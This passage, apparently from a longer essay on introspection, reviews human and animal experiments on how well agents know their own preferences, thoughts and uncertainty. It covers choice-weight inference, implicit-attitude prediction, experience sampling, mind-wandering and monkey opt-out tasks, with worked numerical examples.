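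Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent came closer to the kind of habit that reward builds. In an experiment published in 1984, they asked people to run a simulated sugar factory by setting the size of its workforce and trying to keep output at a target. If *W* is the workforce in hundreds and *P* is output in thousands of tons, the factory followed roughly this rule:

new *P* = 2*W* − old *P* + a small random amount

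Without the random amount, a factory that has just produced 6 and now has a workforce of 7 will produce 8. If the manager then keeps the workforce at 7, output falls back to 6. This will baffle someone who thinks of workers as simply producing sugar.

With practice, people became better at controlling the factory, but no better at answering questions about it. Explaining the system to them improved their answers but not their control. Feedback had evidently shaped their actions without giving them a description of why those actions worked, much as shard theory would predict.

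Still, the questions were about the factory, not the people running it. Someone who can't predict next month's output might still know that they add workers whenever it drops. The experiment shows that people can acquire a skill without being able to state the facts it relies on, but not that they are unaware of their own habits.

### Recovering weights from choices

Researchers can test whether people know what they generally care about by inferring from their choices how much weight they give each consideration, then comparing that with the weight they report. Psychologists have used this method since the 1970s, and researchers have since applied it to language models.

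Suppose that someone is choosing a home to rent and cares only about its size and its kitchen. Each home has a score from 0 to 1 on both, and its value to this person is:

*V* = 0.75 × size + 0.20 × kitchen

The psychologist doesn't know these weights. She offers the person four choices between a larger home, A, and a home with a better kitchen, B.

| Size advantage of A | Kitchen advantage of B | Person chooses | Weight on size ÷ weight on kitchen |
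|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | A | more than 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | B | less than 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | A | more than 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | B | less than 4 |

In the top row, A is better only if 0.1 times the weight on size exceeds 0.3 times the weight on the kitchen, so size must count for more than three times as much as the kitchen. Together, the four choices put the ratio between 3.5 and 4, and the true ratio is 3.75.

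We can also infer something about the person's strategy from the choices. Someone who looked only at size would have chosen A every time. Someone who weighted size and kitchen equally would have chosen B every time, because B's kitchen advantage was always larger than A's size advantage. Someone who noticed only which home was better on each point, and not by how much, would have seen the same comparison in all four rows and had no reason to switch.

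Now suppose the person reports weights of 0.6 on size and 0.3 on the kitchen. They have the order right, but they think size matters only twice as much as the kitchen. With those weights they would have chosen B all four times, so the report is wrong about two of the four choices.

A correlation is a much less strict test. Suppose a third attribute, nearby traffic, has an inferred weight of −0.05 and a reported weight of 0. (Traffic was the same for both homes in the four choices.) The inferred weights are then 0.75, 0.20 and −0.05, the reported weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and their correlation is about 0.98. Someone with a high correlation therefore knows roughly what matters to them and in what order, but may still be quite wrong about the trade-offs.

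Real people are also inconsistent. A common way to allow for this is to let the probability of choosing A rise with its advantage in value:

*P*(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*β*(*V*(A) − *V*(B))))

The number *β* represents how consistent the person is. If *β* is 10, the person will choose A in the top row only 54% of the time, because the two homes are worth almost the same to them. They would choose A about 95% of the time if A were larger by 0.4 and the kitchens were equally good. Researchers learn very little from a single close choice, so they need many choices to estimate someone's weights.

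### How well people reported their weights and strategies

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked each participant to make 100 choices. In two studies people chose between imaginary homes to rent, and in another they chose between real films and then had to watch the trailer for one they had picked. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as the size of a home or the quality of a film's plot, and people had to wait seven seconds before choosing. They knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, but not that they would have to describe it later.

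Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone multiplies each attribute by its weight and adds the results. Morris and colleagues also allowed for the three shortcuts in the example above: using one attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute that counts at all, and looking only at which option is better on each attribute. These combine into six strategies, including the full calculation. The researchers estimated how probable each strategy was given a person's choices, using a statistical procedure that penalized strategies flexible enough to fit almost anything. In tests on simulated choosers, the procedure identified the shortcuts correctly for more than 80% of them. Only 40% of the real participants used the full calculation, so the earlier studies had probably judged many people against weights they never used.

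Participants then read an explanation of each shortcut and rated how well it fitted their choices. They also rated how much they had cared about each attribute, ticked the ones that had mattered, and picked the one that had mattered most. The researchers used several question formats because someone who used a single attribute has no graded weights to report.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
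|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation of reported with inferred weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Share who described their whole strategy correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About 17% of people would have described their strategy correctly by guessing. People knew the things they cared about better than they knew how they had combined them, perhaps because "I mostly looked at size" is easier to notice about oneself than "I ignored how much bigger it was".

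The correlation in the home experiment surprised experts. Morris and colleagues described the experiment to 147 decision scientists and similar specialists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Three predicted 0.80 and none predicted more. But the group's average prediction about the strategies, 36%, was almost exactly right.

Accuracy varied widely around these averages, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Reasoning ability did not predict who would be accurate, and neither did questionnaires about how much insight people thought they had into themselves, which suggests that people judge their own self-insight poorly. Some of the variation is probably noise, because each person's correlation depends on only nine attributes.

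### How outside observers compared

People's reports might be accurate because they have watched themselves choose. To test this, Morris and colleagues ran two more studies. In one, 212 observers each followed the choices of someone from the first home study, and in the other, 209 observers each followed those of someone from the film study. Each observer saw all of that person's options and choices, clicked on the same answers, and then described the person's weights and strategy. Unlike the original choosers, observers earned more money for greater accuracy.

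The choosers still did better. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which was 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the choosers'. The choosers' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the inferred weights as the observers' reports did for homes, and five times as much for films. Choosers were also somewhat more likely to identify the right strategy. They therefore passed the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed, which the women who read the job application had failed.

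It matters who the observers were, though, because a chooser who has always hated cramped homes can report caring about size from that old knowledge, without detecting anything about the last hundred choices. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled the chooser in traits such as age and background did no better than those who didn't. This is only a rough check, because the observers did not include close relatives. A sister would know that the chooser hates cramped homes, while a stranger of the same age and income would not.

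The researchers used a statistical procedure to estimate the weights from the choices alone, then scored everyone's answers against those estimates. No participant could therefore do better than the procedure, and the experiment can't show that people know anything about their weights that their behaviour doesn't reveal. It does show that people get their own weights roughly right without doing the arithmetic, while another person looking at the same evidence often gets them wrong.

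People may also have known their weights because they had chosen them. Someone who decides after three choices to take the biggest home every time has a rule in words and can repeat it at the end. In the home studies, about half of the participants used a single attribute, so many of them may have been doing this. In Ruthenis's model, they would be reporting the planner's instructions to itself rather than reading a habit that reward had built. This explanation is less convincing for people who weighed several attributes, since few of them can have told themselves to count size nearly four times as much as the kitchen.

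Morris and colleagues suggest an experiment using subtle visual cues, which can change how people weigh attributes in ways they would find hard to guess. If people could report such a change in themselves, neither old self-knowledge nor a deliberate rule would easily explain how they knew.

### Predicting one's own automatic associations

Psychologists have run similar experiments on associations that people may not endorse. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures when different categories share a response key. If a person sorts faster when pictures of men share a key with words about mathematics than when the pictures share a key with words about language, the test records an association between men and mathematics. Many researchers used to describe these associations as unconscious.

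Adam Hahn and colleagues challenged that description in 2014. They asked people to predict their results on five tests about different social groups before taking them, and the predictions were surprisingly accurate. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 replications, all of which Hahn had run or closely supervised. After statistical correction, the average correlation between a person's predictions and their scores was 0.56. It was 0.61 in laboratories and 0.37 online.

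People who predict their own scores on tests of stereotypes may just be describing their culture. Anyone who knows which stereotypes are strongest could predict the typical pattern of scores and be roughly right about their own. *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* (Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn, 2022) tested this with 86 people in Germany, who predicted their scores on five tests of gender stereotypes. The researchers compared each person's predictions with their own scores and with those of another person chosen at random, repeating the random pairing 1,000 times.

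People's predictions of their own scores had an average correlation of 0.63 with their actual scores. When the predictions were paired with other people's scores in 1,000 different ways, the correlation averaged 0.56 and never exceeded 0.62. So people knew something specific to themselves, but most of their accuracy came from knowledge that everyone shared. The design made this likely, because two of the five tests ran in the opposite direction from the others, and knowing the usual stereotypes was enough to predict well. The 1,000 pairings also reused the same 86 people, so they provide less evidence than 1,000 independent pairings would.

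*Awareness and Calibration* found that people could predict their results for baked goods too, with an average correlation of 0.41. Cultural knowledge is presumably less useful here, since there is no well-known stereotype about who prefers croissants. But people already know which cakes they like and could base their predictions on that.

Participants could also infer their attitudes from their past behaviour, as the philosopher Jules Holroyd has argued. *A Patchier Picture Still* replies that the participants predicted their results on a test they had not yet taken, and that nobody can observe behaviour that hasn't happened. This reply is weak, because people routinely predict future behaviour from past behaviour.

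The best test would separate people's automatic attitudes from everything else they might use to predict them. *Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* reports eight experiments, with 6,794 participants, that changed people's automatic attitudes in one direction and their stated attitudes in the other. When participants predicted their automatic attitudes, their predictions on average followed their stated attitudes. The predictions were still related to people's own automatic attitudes, but much more strongly among those whose two attitudes agreed (0.38) than among those whose attitudes differed (0.11).

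This is strong evidence that people mostly infer their automatic attitudes. An attitude acquired in a laboratory may be too new or too faint to notice, and people might have better access to associations they have had since childhood. But they have also had years to observe the effects of those associations, so testing older attitudes would make it harder to rule out inference.

Even the accurate predictions had limits. In the study of gender stereotypes, people could tell which of their own associations were stronger, but they were poor at judging how they compared with other people, with a correlation of only 0.24. Goedderz (2023) notes that people who correctly predict the pattern of their scores also tend to underestimate the scores themselves, and are often surprised by the results.

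### Why the experiments disagree

The passers-by in the stocking study had to explain a single choice, and its most important cause was something hardly anyone would think of as a reason. The people choosing homes instead had to describe a pattern in 100 choices, and the researchers gave them a list of the nine attributes that might have mattered.

That list made the task easier but limited what the experiment could detect. The statistical procedure had no weight for whether a home was on the left or right of the screen. Morris and colleagues excluded people who chose the same side more than 80% of the time, but someone with a milder preference could have reported all nine weights perfectly without knowing that position also influenced them. The two results are therefore compatible, since people can know a lot about the considerations they attend to and very little about influences they never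 considered.

A person can also be right about the pattern in their choices but wrong about a particular choice. For example, the agent wrongly cites its sweet tooth as the reason on the one day it drinks lemonade to please a host. One such choice in 100 would barely change the weights inferred from its choices, but it would be the only evidence in a study of a single choice.

The older experiments also tended to select influences that people miss. Nisbett and Wilson remark that anyone who knew that position affected their judgement would try to correct for it, and the effect would disappear. Psychologists who look for surprising influences on choice will therefore find mainly the ones that escape notice, so people's failure to notice them is weak evidence about ordinary preferences. Someone with a strong and familiar preference can easily report it, whether by introspection or by remembering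 what they usually do.

The strength of people's reasons may also matter. People who see little difference between two faces, or between two identical pairs of stockings, have little to report when asked why they chose one. *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* links confabulation to such decisions, as its title indicates.

None of these experiments settles whether people detect their heuristics directly or infer them. As Carruthers would expect, an agent could infer that it cared about size from inner remarks such as "too small" and "that one's bigger", which no observer could hear. How accurately it described its heuristics would then depend on how well it had noticed those thoughts as they occurred. Morris and colleagues questioned their participants only at the end, so someone could have reported all nine weights correctly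 without remembering what they had thought during any particular choice.

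## Studies of what people report about their current thoughts

A passing thought may leave no trace, so psychologists have to ask about it almost as soon as it occurs, and they have little to check the answer against. Reports about preferences are easier to check, because someone's choices over an afternoon can show roughly how much they care about, for example, the size of a home.

### Interrupting people at random

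The psychologist Russell Hurlburt spent decades developing descriptive experience sampling. A participant carries a beeper through an ordinary day and, when it sounds, writes down what was in their mind just before. According to *Pristine Inner Experience and Descriptive Experience Sampling* (2017), participants record about six such moments over three hours, discuss them with an interviewer within 24 hours, and repeat this on four to ten days. The interviewer asks what, if anything, they were experiencing at the moment of the beep, and discourages generalisations about how they usually think.

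Comte objected that nobody can think and watch themselves thinking at the same time. The beep partly avoids this problem because the participant starts observing only when the thought is over. The report then depends on memory of the last second or two, and Byrnes's example of the word "smile" suggests that this memory may already include some hindsight.

Heavey and Hurlburt (2008), in *The phenomena of inner experience*, collected ten moments from each of 30 people. Inner speech was present in 28% of the moments. Images, feelings, attention to sensations for their own sake, and what Hurlburt calls unsymbolised thinking each appeared in about a quarter. The shares add up to more than 100% because one moment can contain several of these. Hurlburt and Akhter (2008) define unsymbolised thinking as having a definite thought without experiencing any words, images or other symbols. If the reports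 are right, people often have this kind of thought, which is the hardest kind for Carruthers's theory to explain.

People's general beliefs about their thinking are quite different from their reports of sampled moments. In *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report*, Heavey, Moynihan and colleagues (2019) asked 260 students how often they had various inner experiences. On average, the students estimated that they spoke to themselves inwardly 68% of the time, had images 66%, feelings 74% and unsymbolised thinking 38%. These students did not carry beepers, so their estimates and the sampled reports come from different people. But *Exploring the Ecological Validity of Thinking on Demand* (2016) describes Hurlburt's finding that many people who believe they often speak inwardly discover, on examining their own sampled moments, that they seldom or never do.

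Ten random moments are enough to cast doubt on such a belief. Someone who really spoke inwardly 68% of the time would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of doing so in at most one of the ten. However, ten moments give a poor estimate of how often a particular person speaks inwardly. Someone who really did so 30% of the time would have about a 15% chance of doing so in at most one of the ten moments, and the same chance of doing so in five or more.

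In studies that use a beeper to sample people's thoughts, the follow-up interview seems to matter as much as the beep. *Inner Speech* (2015) describes an early study in which students filled in a short questionnaire whenever a beeper sounded. They reported an interior monologue about three quarters of the time. Hurlburt's explanation is that people who expect to find inner speech report it without looking carefully, and that his interviews train them out of this. A sceptic could answer that the interviews train people to report less inner speech than they have.

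In a review of *Describing Inner Experience?*, a 2007 book about the method, Piccinini says he did not believe in unsymbolised thinking when he began reading. He then remembered having thoughts that came almost instantly, without words or images. After trying a rough version of the sampling on himself, he changed his mind. He may have corrected a false belief about his own thinking, or the book may have led him to find what it described.

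### Whether the reports can be trusted

In the book, Hurlburt argues with the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who doubts that people know even the current contents of their experience. They gave a beeper to a young graduate called Melanie, interviewed her together on six days, and debated what she told them. Hurlburt tended to believe most of it, though Schwitzgebel was more doubtful.

One of Schwitzgebel's worries is that Melanie could have forgotten details and unknowingly made up new ones between the beep and the interview, which were up to a day apart. Piccinini answers with the work of the psychologists Ericsson and Simon, who compared what people say during a task with what they say later. The later reports generally agreed with the earlier ones but contained less detail. This is reassuring about the main thought. But the interview is meant to draw out more detail than the participant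 wrote down, and if people lose details over time, there is reason to be suspicious of the added ones.

Participants may also start to forget a thought before they pick up a pen to describe it. *How Do You Know If You Were Mind Wandering?* (2024) cites memory experiments in which people completely forgot something within one or two seconds.

Hurlburt proposes to check the method one person at a time. Reports from a participant called Fran suggested that she could experience several mental images at once and keep several conscious activities going. Hurlburt made predictions from this, and tests confirmed them. He also learned that she watched three televisions at the same time and counted money while holding an unrelated conversation. Even Schwitzgebel seems to accept this case. But the case supports a conclusion about how Fran's mind generally works, and she could be right about that while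 misdescribing what was on her mind at a particular beep. Nobody tested Melanie's reports independently.

Brain scans could help check reports of single moments. McKelvie (2018), in a commentary on *Can Inner Experience Be Apprehended in High Fidelity?*, notes that Hurlburt and his colleagues cite differences in brain activity between kinds of reported experience. He stresses that a report is still only an attempt at a faithful description. Such differences suggest that the reports depend on something in the brain, as Lindsey's grounding criterion requires, but the descriptions could still be wrong.

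A stricter test would train a program on brain scans of people deliberately picturing something or speaking inwardly, then check whether its output matched people's reports of their spontaneous thoughts. This would work only if deliberate and spontaneous thoughts involve similar brain activity. *Exploring the Ecological Validity of Thinking on Demand* examined that assumption by comparing deliberate and spontaneous inner speech.

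### Thoughts that people have not noticed

A participant in Hurlburt's studies says what they were thinking, but the beep may have made them notice it. Jonathan Schooler and other psychologists who study mind-wandering try to distinguish having a thought from noticing it. They give people a task that requires steady attention and ask them to report whenever they notice that their mind has wandered. Episodes reported this way are called *self-caught*. The experimenters also interrupt at unpredictable moments to ask whether people are on task, and episodes found this way are called *probe-caught*.

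Suppose a student agrees to press a button as soon as she notices her mind wandering from the chapter she is reading. She starts to think about her holiday but doesn't press the button. When a probe interrupts her, she can say that she was thinking about the beach. The natural explanation is that she was thinking about it without noticing.

*A primer on meta-awareness of mind wandering in schizotypy and schizophrenia* (2025) distinguishes "zoning out" from "tuning out", in which people know that their mind has drifted and let it continue. Schooler and colleagues describe people who zone out as conscious of the topic that has taken their attention but unaware that their mind has drifted.

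The ratio between the two counts is easy to misread. In three earlier studies that *Mind-blanking* cites, people caught themselves between 1.53 and 1.95 times for every time a probe caught them. This does not mean that they noticed about 60% of their episodes. Imagine that someone whose mind is wandering has a constant chance of noticing it, at a rate of *λ* per minute, and that probes arrive at random at a rate of *μ* per minute. If either one ends the episode, then on average:

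self-caught ÷ probe-caught = *λ* ÷ *μ*

With a probe every two minutes, *μ* is 0.5, so a ratio of 1.7 makes *λ* equal to 0.85. The person would take about 70 seconds on average to notice, if nothing else ended the episode first. Using half as many probes would double the ratio even if the person noticed just as quickly as before. Neither count includes episodes that end before the person notices or a probe arrives.

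*Mind-blanking* used the earlier studies' method to study moments when people's minds went blank, which makes comparison with those studies more useful. On average, people reported 5.01 of these moments on their own and 1.23 when probed, a ratio of about 4 to 1. On the simple model above, people notice a blank mind two to three times as quickly as a wandering one, perhaps because no interesting thought is holding their attention.

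A probe might also catch someone who had noticed that they were thinking about other things but not bothered to press the button, so researchers sometimes ask about awareness directly. *Absence without leave or leave without absence* (2018) had people say either that they had been aware of thinking about other things or that they had "just noticed that now". *Media multitasking, mind-wandering, and distractibility*, citing Christoff and colleagues (2009), used a seven-point scale of awareness instead.

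In *Mind Wandering in Chinese Daily Lives* (2012), people said they had noticed their minds wandering in 60% of samples and had not in about 40%. *Comparison of trait and state mind wandering* (2024) likewise says that healthy people report more wandering with awareness than without it.

In the Chinese study, people were willing to let their minds keep wandering in more than half of the samples where they had noticed it. Someone willing to do that might well not press the button, so the button method probably exaggerates how often people are unaware. Asking directly avoids this problem, but people then have to remember whether they had noticed the thought before the probe drew attention to it. These different weaknesses are unlikely to account for every unnoticed episode.

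People can also sometimes catch their minds wandering without introspection. The student may realise that her mind has wandered because she reaches the bottom of a page and remembers none of it. She infers this from her own behaviour, so it fails Lindsey's internality criterion. In *The Neural Markers of Self-Caught and Probe-Caught Mind Wandering* (2021), people responded more slowly during self-caught episodes, so they may tend to notice the lapses that most disrupt their task. Brain-wave changes also differed between self-caught and probe-caught episodes, though the evidence for changes during probe-caught episodes was weak.

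Unnoticed mind-wandering counts against any theory on which having a thought is enough to know that one has it. It fits Byrnes's theory, because a person can think about the beach for some time without also thinking that the beach is on their mind. Ruthenis could say that the planner's feedback loop does not summarise everything, or that the agent does not always use the summary.

### Learning to use a hidden brain state

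The student can report her thought as soon as someone asks. Cortese, Lau and Kawato (2020), in *Unconscious reinforcement learning of hidden brain states supported by confidence*, studied whether reward could teach people to act on a brain state that they apparently could not report even when asked.

Eighteen people first lay in a scanner and judged whether dots were moving left or right. The researchers used these scans to train a decoder, a program that classified patterns of brain activity as "left" or "right". It used activity in the visual cortex for half of the participants and in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, for the others.

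A week later the participants began three sessions of a gambling task. On each trial they saw a blank screen, then faint dots. They said which way the dots seemed to be moving, rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and chose between options A and B. One option had about an 80% chance of paying 30 yen, and the other about a 20% chance. The participants did not know that the better option depended on how the decoder classified their brain activity before the dots appeared. In the first two sessions the dots moved at random, so they gave no clue to the better option.

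In the second session, people chose the better option 53.9% of the time, significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. In the first session they chose it 52.4% of the time, which could have been luck, and the improvement between sessions was not statistically significant. The benefit was tiny. If *p* is the share of better choices, the chance of a reward is 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), which is 52.3% when *p* is 0.539. Over the 134 or so trials in a session, that is about three more rewards than expected from guessing.

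Simpler habits could have produced such a small effect. Repeating an option after a win and switching after a loss would explain the first session, but not the second. People could also have done better than chance by favouring one option, because the decoder produced one answer more often than the other. If it produced "left" on 54% of trials, and A was the better option on those trials, someone who always chose A would be right 54% of the time. But if this explained the effect, people with more lopsided decoders would have done better overall, and they did not.

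The researchers also compared two learning rules, both simpler forms of temporal-difference learning. In one, people keep a single value for each option, whatever their brain state. In the other, they keep a separate value *Q* for each option *a* in each brain state *s*. With *r* again as the reward and *α* as the learning rate, the update is:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

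An agent can follow the rule that includes *s* only if its learning is sensitive to the hidden state. In the second session, a version of the rule that allowed for frequent mistakes about the state fitted the data from 14 of the 18 people better, even after a penalty for its extra complexity.

Yet in those two sessions people's answers about the dots matched the decoder no more often than chance. Questionnaires after the experiment indicated that they had not known the rule, and they did not learn that their brain activity had controlled the rewards until the researchers told them. In the third session, the researchers gradually made the dots move in the direction that the decoder had detected. Sixteen of the 18 people then worked out the rule and could state it, and the share of better choices rose to 71%. Reward therefore seems to have made an inner state slightly useful to people before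 they knew anything about it.

The evidence that participants learned is stronger than the evidence that they knew nothing. They earned no money for correct answers about the dots, and a brain state that the decoder classified as "left" may not have felt like leftward movement. A participant might also have vaguely sensed when to choose A, which a question about the dots would not have detected and a later questionnaire might not have either.

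People's confidence carried some information about the hidden state. In the second session, the share of better choices rose by about five percentage points with each step up the confidence scale, although people were rating their judgement of the dots and had not yet chosen an option. Confidence also tended to be higher when their brain activity fell more clearly on one side of the decoder's boundary. This resembles a hunch as Ruthenis describes it, in which the planner receives a strength without an explanation.

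Cortese and colleagues think that confidence may help the brain find the state that matters. People whose confidence had tracked their accuracy best a week earlier tended to do better in the first two sessions, with a correlation of 0.56. Confidence in those sessions was no different after a reward than after a loss. But the researchers did not manipulate confidence, and they accept that it might merely reflect a successful search for the state.

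*The value of confidence* (2022) gives some support to the idea that confidence can drive learning. When people stopped receiving feedback on their choices, they became more confident and chose more consistently. Models that used confidence as a learning signal fitted their behaviour best. An agent that learned this way could also become steadily more confident in a mistake.

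## Animals and small neural networks trained by reward to judge their own states

The people who gambled in the scanner learned to use a hidden brain state, but they also had a lifetime of earlier learning that nobody had recorded. Researchers know much more about what a laboratory animal has been rewarded for, and they know everything that has shaped a small neural network. This makes it easier to ask whether reward can teach an agent to act on its own states. Animals and small networks can't describe their thoughts, so researchers look for behaviour that seems to require an agent to know its own state.

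### The option to decline a test

Most of the animal experiments use an *opt-out task*. The animal is given tests of varying difficulty and may decline any of them, either for a small but certain reward or to move on to the next one. An animal that can tell when it is likely to fail should decline mostly the hard tests.

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, used such a task to study memory. A monkey saw a picture on a touchscreen, waited, and then chose whether to take a test. If it took the test, it got a food it liked for picking the picture it had seen and nothing for picking a different one. Declining the test always earned a food it liked less. On some trials the monkey had to take the test.

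The monkeys declined more often after long delays, when they were more likely to have forgotten the picture. They also did better on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take, which would not be expected if they declined at random. Suppose a monkey has forgotten the picture on half of the trials, and each test shows four pictures. It is always right when it remembers and right a quarter of the time when it guesses, so it gets 62.5% of forced tests right. If it declined half of the tests at random, it would still get 62.5% of the others right, but if it declined exactly those for which it had forgotten the picture, it would get all the others right.

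Later experiments found the same pattern with other kinds of memory. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, monkeys had to remember the order of two pictures from a list, and they were more likely to decline the test when few other pictures had come between the two. *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (2025) found that six monkeys judged their own memory accurately both during the delay and at the time of the test.

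The psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues had begun with perception. In a 1995 experiment described by Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) in *Animal Metacognition*, a dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any lower tone, down to 1,200 Hz. A third response replaced the trial with an easier one. The dolphin used it most for tones about 14 Hz below 2,100, roughly an eighth of a semitone, which was the smallest difference he could hear. On easy trials he swam to the paddles so fast that his wave sometimes soaked the equipment, and on hard ones he hesitated and wavered.

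The tones the dolphin declined were the ones that had most often led to a timeout, a period without any chance of food. He might have learned to avoid those tones without knowing that he was unsure.

### How declining can pay without self-knowledge

An invented example shows how this could happen. A monkey looks at a box of dots and answers "sparse" or "dense". A correct answer is worth 1. An error is worth −2, because the timeout costs the monkey several chances to earn food. Declining is worth 0. If the probability of a correct answer is *p*, the average reward for answering is:

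*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2

| Box | Correct answers | Average reward for answering | Reward for declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the boundary | 95% | 0.85 | 0 |
| Fairly close | 80% | 0.40 | 0 |
| Close | 60% | −0.20 | 0 |
| At the boundary | 50% | −0.50 | 0 |

The monkey can learn these averages with the same rule that Cortese and colleagues fitted to their gamblers. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting value of 0, an error on a box at the boundary lowers the value of answering to −0.2. A correct answer then raises it to −0.08, and another error lowers it to −0.272. If the monkey still answers sometimes, the value will end up near −0.5. Declining never earns a reward, but it becomes the best option for any box that the monkey gets right less than two thirds of the time. The monkey only has to learn how much reward each answer has brought on average for boxes that look like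 this one.

Such a monkey would also do better on tests it chose to take than on tests it was forced to take. The same box looks slightly different each time. Suppose a particular sparse box looks clearly sparse half the time and borderline the other half, and the monkey is right 90% of the time when the box looks clearly sparse and 50% of the time when it looks borderline. It will get 70% of its forced tests on this box right. If it can decline tests, and does so whenever the box looks borderline, it will get 90% of the tests it takes right.

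In 2008 Smith, Beran and colleagues used formal models to show that simple processes of this kind could produce behavior that looked like monitoring in many existing experiments, including some of Smith's own. Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, then argued that simple reinforcement learning could also explain newer experiments designed to rule it out. Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, lists his own experiment on rats and Hampton's on monkeys among the results that Le Pelley's model reproduces.

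Crystal's rats classified a noise as short or long. They earned six pellets for a correct answer, none for an error and three for declining to answer, and they declined more often when the noise was of intermediate length. But a rat that guesses between two levers also earns three pellets on average, so declining gained it no extra food even if it knew that it was guessing. The result may therefore reflect rats' preference for a sure reward as much as their knowledge of themselves. Crystal first took it as evidence that rats know when they don't know, but he changed his mind because of the models.

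### Rewards in the wrong order

Smith and colleagues made two monkeys complete a whole block of sparse-dense trials before delivering any consequences. They then gave the monkeys all the food first and all the timeouts afterwards, so that the monkeys could not link a timeout to the box that had caused it. One of the two still declined trials selectively.

Boxes in density groups 1 to 13 counted as sparse, but the monkey acted as if the boundary were at group 9. When he answered, he was correct on 95% of the boxes in group 6 and 24% of those in group 13, yet he declined both groups equally often. If he had declined boxes because they had rarely earned him rewards, he should have declined group 13 far more often. Smith and colleagues conclude that whether he declined depended on his own decisions about the boxes and not on the rewards.

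Crystal replies that the 2008 model covers these results as well. In that model, the answer "sparse" is strongest for the sparsest boxes and weakens as they become denser, and "dense" does the opposite. Declining has the same strength everywhere, and the strongest response wins. With 60 levels of density, *x*, the strengths might be:

- Sparse: e^(−0.1(*x* − 1))
- Dense: e^(−0.1(60 − *x*))
- Decline: 0.2

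Declining is then the strongest response between levels 17 and 44. If "dense" becomes four times as strong, the two answers are equally strong at about level 23.6 instead of 30.5, and the monkey declines from about level 17 to level 30. The range is always centered on the point where the two answers are equally strong, wherever the true boundary is. If forced to answer, the monkey would usually be right at level 18 and wrong at level 29, but it would decline both about equally often. The real monkey received brief trial-by-trial feedback on the easiest boxes, which could have produced strengths like these.

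The same calculation shows why fitting a model to the behaviour can't settle the dispute. Another modeller could say that the monkey monitors its confidence and declines whenever the box looks to be between levels 17 and 44, and that model would predict exactly the same choices. The monkey's declining tracks a fact about the monkey, namely where its two tendencies are evenly matched, but the monkey may not represent that fact.

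### What the simple models explain less easily

Some experiments make it harder for the animal to associate particular stimuli with a timeout. In one, two rhesus monkeys judged whether two boxes had the same density of dots, so the density of one box alone did not indicate whether a trial was hard. The monkeys declined the hardest comparisons, and their response pattern had a correlation of 0.98 with that of six people. Other monkeys moved from judging density to judging the length of lines or the shape of ellipses, and still declined the hardest trials even though they received no immediate feedback. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, likewise moved monkeys between tasks to check that they were not relying on cues from the task they had learned.

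The monkeys' choices in Hampton's task are even harder to explain as avoidance of particular pictures. Each picture was sometimes the right answer and sometimes a wrong one, and the monkeys had to decide whether to take the test before they saw it. Declining therefore had to depend on something like the strength of the monkey's memory. Supporters of the simple models accept this but treat the weak memory as an internal stimulus that the monkey can learn to respond to, as it would to a light. Smith and colleagues object that if everything in the mind counts as a stimulus, a person's conscious doubt is also just a response to one.

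Both sides have a point, but even if the reply is right, a good deal of the case for self-knowledge remains. If a monkey learns from reward to respond to the strength of its own memory, its response causally depends on an internal state through a route that doesn't involve its behaviour. That meets Lindsey's criteria of grounding and internality, whether or not anyone calls the process associative. Meeting them doesn't settle whether the monkey represents the weak memory *as* a weak memory.

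Smith and colleagues also point to animals that fail. Six capuchin monkeys easily learned to give a "middle" response to boxes of medium density when it earned food, but they hardly ever declined those same boxes when declining was the better choice. Five of the six still hardly ever declined after the researchers lengthened the timeout to 90 seconds, long enough for about 30 correct answers. Pigeons have mostly failed too, even when they got food for declining. Smith and colleagues argue that these animals should have succeeded if simple association were enough, because they are very good at learning associations.

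This argument is weaker for the capuchins than for the pigeons. The "middle" response earned food directly, whereas the benefit of declining was avoiding timeouts, and a simple learner may well learn the first faster. Crystal adds that failing one version of a task doesn't show that an animal lacks the ability, and cites later work in which capuchins did change how often they declined according to the risk. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, consider it still unclear whether capuchins monitor their own minds, but report a consensus that great apes and some macaques do.

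### Being unsure and knowing it

That consensus concerns *metacognition*, the monitoring or control of one's own mental processes, a word researchers use in two senses. Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, agrees with Smith that simple association doesn't explain the monkeys' behavior, but he distinguishes controlling one's thinking from representing it. Subias and colleagues describe his alternative, in which an uncertain monkey feels anxious about a test or judges it risky, and acts on that feeling or judgment. Similarly, an agent that put back a can of lemonade because it felt uneasy would not need to think "I am unsure about this can".

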